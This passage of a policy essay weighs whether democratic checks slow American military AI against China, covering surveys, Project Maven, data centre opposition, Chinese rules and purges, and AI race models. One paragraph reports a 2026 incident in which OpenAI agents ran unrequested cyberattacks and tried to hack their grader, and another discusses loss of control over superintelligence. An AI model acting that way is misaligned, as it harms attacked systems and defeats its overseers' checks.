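Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country, but people were not against military AI in general. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to what the researchers had expected, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without such a dangerous technology. Public worry about AI is therefore a poor guide to how much the public would restrain an army.

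Some objections are probably firmer than others. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of an attitude depends on moral conviction and on whether a person objects to the weapon itself or to its likely results. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has less reason to change their mind when China builds such a machine than someone who worries about accidents.

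#### A brake that releases late

If opposition weakens when a rival moves ahead, public opinion mostly slows a country while it is in front. A democracy would then be less likely to knowingly let a rival stay ahead in weapons for long. But a country that started work only after its rival had fielded a system would be behind by the full time it needed to develop its own.

Researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them would shorten the time a country needs to field them later, although a country with a tested design would still have to manufacture it and train crews. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey by a Washington technology think tank, 49 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to research such weapons but not deploy them, 21 per cent wanted to deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even research.

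The pattern also gives governments a reason to exaggerate what their rivals have. If leaders in each country point to the other's programme, both publics may support weapons they would otherwise oppose.

Public opinion might make leaders reluctant to use a weapon they already own. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* describes norms as raising the political stakes of using a disturbing weapon, because leaders have to defend it as necessary or exceptional. There is little sign of this with AI so far. American forces used AI to choose and rank targets in Iran, but humans approved the strikes, so the campaign did not test the public's strongest objection, which is to AI striking without human approval.

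### Project Maven and the engineers

In 2018 Google's employees pushed the company out of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to sort drone video. Google had worked on it since 2017, and most employees found out only in early 2018. By April more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned.

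On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

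Other companies took the work. Palantir became Maven's main software supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In February 2019, Microsoft employees protested against a contract to supply the US Army with headsets. Chief executive Satya Nadella kept the contract, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions.

The Pentagon had nine months to replace Google between Greene's announcement and the end of the contract. It may have lost some time and expertise, but nobody has published an estimate of how much, and Maven was ready for the war with Iran in 2026.

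Google later reversed its position. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it fired about 50 workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal.

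Google's engineers had power in 2018 because the company needed their rare skills and they could easily find other jobs. Large layoffs since then have made resigning riskier, and AI now writes much of the code at leading companies. A protest would also have to spread to several suppliers to deny the Pentagon a technology. Refusals by companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's in 2026, may now matter more than employee protests. Most Americans think technology companies should be free to set such limits, according to ITIF.

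### Local refusal of data centres

Opposition to data centres has had the most visible effect, because a town can block one without waiting for Congress. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, most often because of electricity costs (Texas Scorecard, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 2026). In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that offered a neutral answer, 49 per cent were opposed and 30 per cent were neutral.

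RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that Politico found more people supporting a data centre than opposing one, 37 per cent to 28. But support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre would add $5 to a monthly energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. This suggests companies could reduce opposition by paying for the power they use. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills.

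Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American data centre projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These sums cover whole projects that would take years to build, so they are hard to compare with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. A blocked project may move elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue, but the developer continued with plans to build it outside the city limits. Companies can also build abroad, for example in the Gulf states, though Washington would then have less control over the chips.

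Suppose that local opposition cost American developers a fifth of the computing power they would otherwise have. A tenfold advantage over China would become eightfold. If the model lead rises with the logarithm of that advantage, which is only a rough assumption, a seven-month lead would shrink to

7 × log(8) / log(10) ≈ 6.3 months.

A loss of about three weeks is small, but no one has shown that the AI laws now in force cause a loss that large. The loss could grow if states banned all new data centres or if power companies could not serve the remaining sites. No one seems to have traced the late release of a frontier model to a refused permit.

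### The midterms and a proposed ban

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, after candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those that favoured safety rules did well. Even if few voters chose a candidate because of AI, these results could affect legislators, because supporting regulation now looks less risky for their careers.

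The election has not delayed any model yet. The new Congress takes office in January 2027. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

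The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

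A pause could shrink the American lead far more than any AI law now in force. If American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would fall to one month. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil. American forces could also use the time to field existing models. The narrower ban would allow other AI research to continue, but it would remove the main way a lead of a few months might become much larger. Whether a ban would leave the United States less secure depends partly on whether China accepted the same limits, which the bill cannot require it to do.

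## What slows authoritarian states

The claim that democratic constraints are a drag assumes that law and public opinion slow democracies more than anything slows authoritarian states. A slower America would fall behind only if China kept advancing. China is the main test because it is the only authoritarian state near the AI frontier.

### The case for an authoritarian edge

China's government can collect data, direct money and overrule local objections in ways that no American government can. Its 2021 privacy law restricts companies but puts few practical limits on the police. In 2022 many people still thought data would decide the AI contest. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) cites the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who called data the new oil and China the new OPEC.

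*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) describes how the Chinese state directs money. In May 2024 China put $47.5 billion into the third round of its "Big Fund" for chipmaking. The finance ministry is the biggest shareholder, and six state-owned banks contributed. The state also owns all the land and can sell plots cheaply to favoured firms. A Chinese company that objects to an order has no independent court to hear its complaint, whereas Anthropic had one in San Francisco.

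Data centres are easier to build in China than in the United States. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which don't generate power all the time, but Chinese developers are still less likely to have to wait for electricity or local approval.

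The Chinese public also seems keener on AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Fear of criticising a national goal may have inflated the Chinese figure, but the gap is still wide. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027.

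These advantages should help China spread AI through its economy more than they help it build the best model. The fund's $47.5 billion, to be spent over several years, is about 7 per cent of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

### Police cameras and protest

The best evidence that autocracy can help AI comes from a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. The four economists combined three sets of records:

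- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports
- almost three million government purchasing contracts, including about 28,000 between police or other security agencies and facial-recognition firms
- the software that 7,837 such firms registered with the government.

The economists first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have had more protests and bought more technology anyway, so the economists ran a second test using only unrest they could attribute to the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather in the street, but give the police no other obvious reason to buy facial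 recognition. The effect was larger in this test, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Police AI also appears to reduce unrest. Weather that usually brought out protesters had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police owned one standard deviation more AI. This is the study's least certain finding, since the main estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and banks, had no such effect, which suggests that the police systems were responsible.

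The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think the firms gained from the police data as well as the money, because they could reuse what they learned from the data. They use the term "AI-tocracy" for a regime that is strengthened by AI and whose purchases lead to more AI development.

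#### Does it apply to frontier models or weapons?

Facial recognition improves with more pictures of faces, and the Chinese police have more of them than anyone else. But a frontier model learns mostly from text and code, and its developer needs enormous computing power, which police contracts don't provide. None of China's leading model developers in 2026 began as a facial-recognition company. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and, according to Bradford and colleagues, developed without government money or close supervision. The study also counts new products, most of which were, by its own account, small improvements.

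AI-tocracy is more relevant to weapons that have to recognise objects in video than to other weapons, because facial recognition requires similar skills. But a police force collects new pictures every day, while an army at peace collects almost no pictures of combat. The paper therefore shows that an autocracy can be very good at the AI it uses on its own people, but it is weaker evidence about the AI that autocracy would need against another state.

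### Rules and political risk for companies

China regulates the release of chatbots more strictly than any of the Western AI laws now in force. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. Its output must reflect "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024 turned this into tests:

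- At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 questions.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public five and a half months later, on 31 August. Europeans waited almost four months for Google's Bard. Some of the Chinese delay may have been ordinary product work. Government registration has since become routine, with 346 services approved by March 2025, but it can still be slow. An employee of one company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had at first failed the review for no clear reason and that the whole process took months.

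The rules do not apply to research or to services that the Chinese public can't use, so they delay Chinese customers' access to AI more than they delay Chinese developers' work. Like the EU AI Act, they hardly restrict laboratories and don't restrict armies.

Developers have more to fear from sudden political decisions. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. The following April they fined Alibaba, which Ma also co-founded, $2.8 billion. China has since written more of its powers over technology companies into law, but officials still decide when to use them, according to Perry World House's *Engineering Competition*.

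Political pressure seems to have delayed at least one important model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, and the model missed its planned May launch. The account comes from unnamed sources, but if it is right, official encouragement set back one of China's best laboratories by months, longer than any American AI law is known to have delayed a developer.

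China also tries to keep people and companies from leaving. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Such controls may keep skills in China for now, but they also give ambitious founders a reason to start their next company elsewhere.

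### When officials hide bad news

Farrell and colleagues doubt that more data helps autocracies make better decisions. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased algorithm can expose the mistake by protesting, suing or voting. In an autocracy, people hide what they think and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI system trained on those reports would repeat the regime's own beliefs and make them look scientific. The more leaders trusted the system, the less their decisions would reflect the facts. They argue this from theory and do not measure it.

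Chinese industrial policy provides some evidence for the first part of the argument, which concerns officials. After the central government called for a chip industry in 2014, cities rushed to start projects. Projects in Wuhan, Chengdu and Nanjing stalled or went bankrupt. Corruption also wasted money, and in 2022 investigators detained a former head of the Big Fund, the national chip investment fund. Bradford and colleagues blame officials' reluctance to send bad news upwards and the lack of outside checks on state funding. The government took ten years to react, and only Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong took part in the fund's 2024 round.

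Something similar may have happened with AI data centres. Local governments and investors in China announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80 per cent of the new computing power was unused. That would be a serious loss for a country short of good chips.

China's leaders also have a way to learn that does not depend entirely on reports. Local officials try out their own policies, and the central leadership decides which ones to spread, according to the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (quoted in Wu 2025). This can show which policies work before a mistake is made nationwide. However, an official whose career depends on an experiment has a strong incentive to call it a success.

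The American government makes expensive mistakes too. Bradford and colleagues point out that corporate lobbying weakens US technology controls and that Congress often fails to pass widely supported bills. They see American policy as hard to start and sustain, and Chinese policy as quick to start but hard to correct. Most of their evidence comes from the chip industry, where a factory takes years to build. A private developer such as DeepSeek finds out within weeks whether a new training method works, so slow correction should be a smaller problem for AI models than for factories or weapons.

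#### Russia

Russia shows how badly an autocrat can misjudge a war. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a University of Chicago working paper, models mathematically how this can happen. In the model, repression makes a ruler safer today but gives him more to lose if he loses power. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they are less likely to stop a bad decision. The bad decision then leads to more repression.

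The invasion also drove away people Russia needed for AI. The country's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022, and Russia has no model near the frontier. Although a leader's bad information led to the war, Russian soldiers and engineers adapted quickly once they were fighting. By 2024 they were using drones guided through long fibre-optic cables, which Ukrainian jammers couldn't block, and Ukraine had to catch up.

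### What Chinese military writers complain about

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to move from mechanised to networked and then to "intelligentised" forces, in which AI plays a central part. Stokes (2024) told an American congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing considers these stages necessary to keep up with changes in warfare. Chinese experts are enthusiastic about the goal, but many doubt that the PLA is close to it.

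The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied what these experts tell one another. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead, and they described several problems:

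- **Data.** Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that some military records were on paper and that units seldom digitised them. Others said that the services didn't share data or keep track of what they had.
- **Combat experience.** China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its AI has to learn from exercises and simulations that may not resemble a real battle.
- **Networks.** Drones and sensors often can't send what they collect to a processing centre in real time, and jamming would make this worse.
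- **Testing.** The PLA lacked common standards for testing AI weapons. One article complained that equipment was being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions".
- **Trust.** Commanders may not follow advice that a system can't explain. Several writers feared that such systems would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake.

The complaints about trust suggest that an authoritarian army won't field a system just because it works in a demonstration. The American captain who postponed an AI update off Yemen had much the same worry, and US Army officials described their own data as scattered and unlabelled. Bresnick notes the similarity but thinks China may have particular trouble with military data, high-end sensors, standards and testing.

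The articles are limited evidence. Their authors may not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. An engineer who wants funding also has a reason to describe a gap. Bresnick found the articles partly by searching for terms such as "strategic stability", which probably turned up more worried authors than a search for "logistics" would have. All the articles were written before the PLA could use a model like DeepSeek's.

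Party control may be another obstacle. In PLA units, a political commissar shares authority with the commander, and party committees make the major decisions. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that this centralised decision-making could limit the value of AI that advises commanders. A system that offers a brigade commander three options in ten seconds saves little time if he must then wait an hour for approval. But senior leaders might also use AI to direct distant units themselves, which would suit a centralised army.

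### Purges and purchases

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed many of the officers who would have to carry out these plans. In 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the PLA's weapons-buying department, for corruption. In October 2025 it expelled nine more senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Of the seven men named to the commission in 2022, only Xi and one other remained in good standing.

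The purges have delayed weapons contracts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that the arms revenue of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, while the combined arms revenue of the world's top 100 grew. SIPRI attributed the fall to corruption cases that had led officials to postpone or cancel contracts. At Norinco, which makes tanks and other equipment for the army, arms revenue fell by 31 per cent.

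Nobody has published a similar figure for military AI. Officers who fear investigation are probably slower to sign contracts with unfamiliar firms and less willing to report that a system has failed. The PLA could gain in the longer run if its new buyers are more honest. American leaders have also dismissed senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 2025, but on a much smaller scale and without a comparable drop in arms sales.

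The PLA has kept buying despite the turmoil. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines its published requests to suppliers, which include technology to recognise people by their faces or gait and tools to make and detect deepfakes. The requests are unusually specific, probably because the PLA wants to attract commercial firms from outside the traditional arms industry. Some of the firms that sold cameras to the police could presumably compete for this work. However, the requests don't show whether the PLA has received what it wants.

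DeepSeek's R1 gives a better idea of how quickly the PLA can adopt AI. The company published the model on 20 January 2025. In February, Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, Reuters later reported. By March, a PLA hospital in Wuhan had installed R1 to help doctors with diagnoses, according to the South China Morning Post. These cases lend some support to Anthropic's claim that an authoritarian state can field a new capability in weeks, at least for open-weight models. But the hospital's use was not military in any important sense, and a manufacturer's presentation doesn't show that soldiers have the vehicle or trust it.

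*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognise how difficult it is to combine AI with existing forces. They also saw that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

### Do democracies fight better?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether democracies have an advantage in war. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states since 1816. Democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, and dictatorships 60 per cent. When another state attacked them, democracies won 63 per cent and dictatorships 34 per cent.

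Reiter and Stam give two reasons why democracies tend to win wars. Elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, because they lose office if they lose a war and because open debate exposes weak plans. Soldiers from democracies also show more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam found little support for another popular explanation, that democracies are richer or mobilise their economies better.

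Michael Desch replied the same year that many of the victories were poor evidence, because the democracy was far stronger than its enemy or had a powerful autocratic ally, as Britain and the United States had in the Soviet Union. He concluded that the type of government hardly affects who wins. In 2009 Alexander Downes reanalysed the data, counting draws as well as wins and losses and separating states that started a war from those that joined later. The democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. Downes also used Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam to show that an elected leader may enter a war with poor prospects because he fears the political consequences of staying out.

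The statistics are weak evidence about AI because they cover few wars that democracies started, and technology was only one of many differences between the sides. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 would be hard to count as a win, since the regime was still in power months later.

Reiter and Stam's reasoning is more useful than their percentages because it identifies the flow of honest information as a military advantage. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that autocracies differ greatly in how well they fight. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers, restrict training and keep decisions at the top, and their armies fight badly. Other autocracies, such as North Vietnam, let their officers train and make decisions, and their armies fight well. China's purges make it look more like the first kind, although the PLA also trains intensively for a war over Taiwan.

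### The difference in delay

Only the difference between the two countries' delays can offset a lead in models. Public evidence allows a rough comparison for a few tasks.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a chatbot to the public | Usually no legal wait | About 5½ months for Ernie Bot in 2023 |
| Putting a general model into non-combat military use | Almost 9 months to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil | About 2 months for DeepSeek's R1 at one hospital |
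| Clearing an unmanned aircraft for operations | About 7 years for one helicopter | No published figure |

For the second task, a seven-month American lead in models would give

fielded lead = 7 + 2 − 9 = 0 months.

The two sides would be even. This comparison is the best case for the drag claim, but it sets one hospital against a portal for three million people. Those people could already use Gemini while they waited for ChatGPT. The delay came from negotiations and technical work inside the Pentagon, and no law, court or vote is known to have caused it.

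China could cancel a seven-month lead by fielding a similar aircraft only a tenth faster. It may be able to, because it has more factories and can ignore local objections. But the PLA's own writers describe weak testing and poor data, the purges have delayed contracts, and no published evidence shows that China's whole process of fielding weapons is faster.

China's political system seems to slow it most when someone has to report a failure, while the American system seems to cause the most delay when an agency has to agree on terms with a supplier or find money in a fixed budget. Both armed forces also struggle with scattered data, incompatible equipment and commanders who distrust AI. Repealing every American AI law would solve none of these shared problems, so it would do little to change which side fields a weapon first.

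## Whether restraint costs security or adds to it

People who argue that democratic constraints make a state less secure by slowing it down seldom defend the premise that a slower state is less secure. The premise fails if a state that hurries is more likely to cause an accident or a war that also hurts it. It also fails if the checks that slow a state down give it AI that works better in the field.

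### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects the chance of an accident. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Luck gives each team a capability somewhere between zero and a maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so

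score = capability − safety,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. A winner that chose a safety of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of building AI that works and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster. Bessent implied roughly the second view when he said nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

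Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth almost s − 0.3 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity). At an enmity of 1, letting the leader win is worth nothing, so the follower overtakes whenever s is above 0.3. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5 the leader can afford a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general,

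leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The maximum capability shows how much skill matters. If it is 2, the most capable team can lead the weakest by two points, while dropping every precaution gains only one point.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
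|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and so can more knowledge of their capabilities. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Open information can still be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low, as with two teams at a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

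When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It would also win if every team took full precautions, so the competition adds danger without changing the winner. A leader that is far enough ahead can be as careful as it likes and still win, which supports Anthropic's argument for a long lead over China. But each American company's closest competitors are other American companies, so a long lead over China wouldn't let any of them slow down.

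The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't predictions about real laboratories. In the model, whoever finishes first wins the whole prize, which fits only the strongest version of the first-mover claim. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although a careful team might build a better weapon.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence are also reasons not to run it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, a race has three dangers.

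- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack first, much as in the theory of deterrence by sabotage. If the rival can steal the leader's work, it will keep up, and if it can't, it may use force.
- **Loss of control.** AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves so fast that other states have no time to respond. The people trying to control it would have very little time too, and an uncontrolled system that can defeat any army would threaten its owner first.
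- **Damage to democracy.** Whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country as well as China. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so legislators and voters would have little say.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without much risk of war, and object to each. If its rivals did not understand what superintelligence means, there would be no race to win. If it tried to keep the project secret, the data centres would be too large to hide. If its rivals expected to win themselves, the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

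The argument works well against people who want a race because they expect AI to bring dominance, but it is much weaker against a government that wants better hacking tools for the next seven months, because no rival would start a nuclear war over those. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### How much trust is enough

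In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
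| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Fairly crude inspections might give a government that much confidence that its rival will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs behind the 11 per cent figure only as an example, and changing them one at a time gives very different results.

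| Payoffs | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0 | 86% |
| Racing alone is worth 10 or more | No level is high enough |

The main objection to the paper is that an agreement without good verification favours the cheater. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, a state that holds back alone ends up at its rival's mercy, yet in the example that outcome is only one point worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race is nearly as bad, since it may end in war or an uncontrolled AI.

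Another of their examples requires much more confidence that China will hold back. In it, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build it. It should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that China will too. Adding the risks of war and of damage to democracy to the 10 per cent could make holding back the better choice, but nobody has good estimates of these risks.

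#### Checking that a rival has stopped

States have cheated on agreements that nobody could check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union seems to have gained little, since American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 of its own citizens. A cheater would gain far more from a weapon that cancelled nuclear deterrence.

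Inspections worked better for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in under four years. But missiles are easy to recognise, and businesses don't depend on them.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why such treaties are rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but governments won't let them see enough to learn military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't yet part of the wider economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Satellites could spot its data centres, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips could help.

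By autumn 2026, the first condition seemed less likely to hold, because the companies automating AI research also sold chatbots and coding tools. An inspector looking for a dangerous project would probably have to examine the companies' ordinary research, which contains their most valuable secrets.

### Accountability as a source of strength

An accountable armed force has to test its weapons, answer to people outside the chain of command and explain its mistakes. Supporters argue that these duties make a force stronger. The evidence comes mostly from older weapons and from wars against insurgents.

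Testing reveals a weapon's faults before it is used in combat. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. The torpedo ran too deep, often exploded early, and sometimes hit a ship without exploding at all. The office in charge blamed the submarine crews, and the Navy took almost two years to fix all the faults. The new torpedo had reached the fleet on time but was of little use. Democratic institutions can also ignore criticism, as this office did until commanders in the Pacific ran their own tests.

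Outsiders can **correct a military's errors**. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military said it had stopped a bomber. New York Times reporters showed that the targeted driver worked for an aid group, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike. An army that could suppress such a story might keep using the same faulty method. But an army may learn little even when its mistake is exposed, and the Pentagon punished nobody for this one.

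AI companies had a comparable case in 2026, which Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models). A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. A government that fielded such agents in a hurry might accidentally attack a hospital, an ally or China.

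Allies may share more with a country whose rules they trust. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans could not challenge American surveillance in court. A new agreement took effect in 2023, after the United States created a way for Europeans to complain about surveillance. That case concerned commercial data, but military AI also needs data that one country can't collect alone, such as sonar recordings of foreign submarines.

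**Legitimacy** has the best numerical evidence. A 2010 paper on Afghanistan and Iraq by Luke Condra and three colleagues found that a typical incident in which international forces killed Afghan civilians led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. A targeting system that made fewer such mistakes would therefore protect soldiers as well as civilians. The effect would matter less in a naval war over Taiwan, where most of the people under attack would be in uniform.

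No one has compared accountable and unaccountable armed forces using similar AI, so the claim that accountability adds to security remains an inference. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI the way people judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and don't crash. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that people tolerate serious AI failures but not airline crashes. But airlines became safe through decades of accident reports, and military AI has had little time to build a similar record.

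#### Rules written for peacetime

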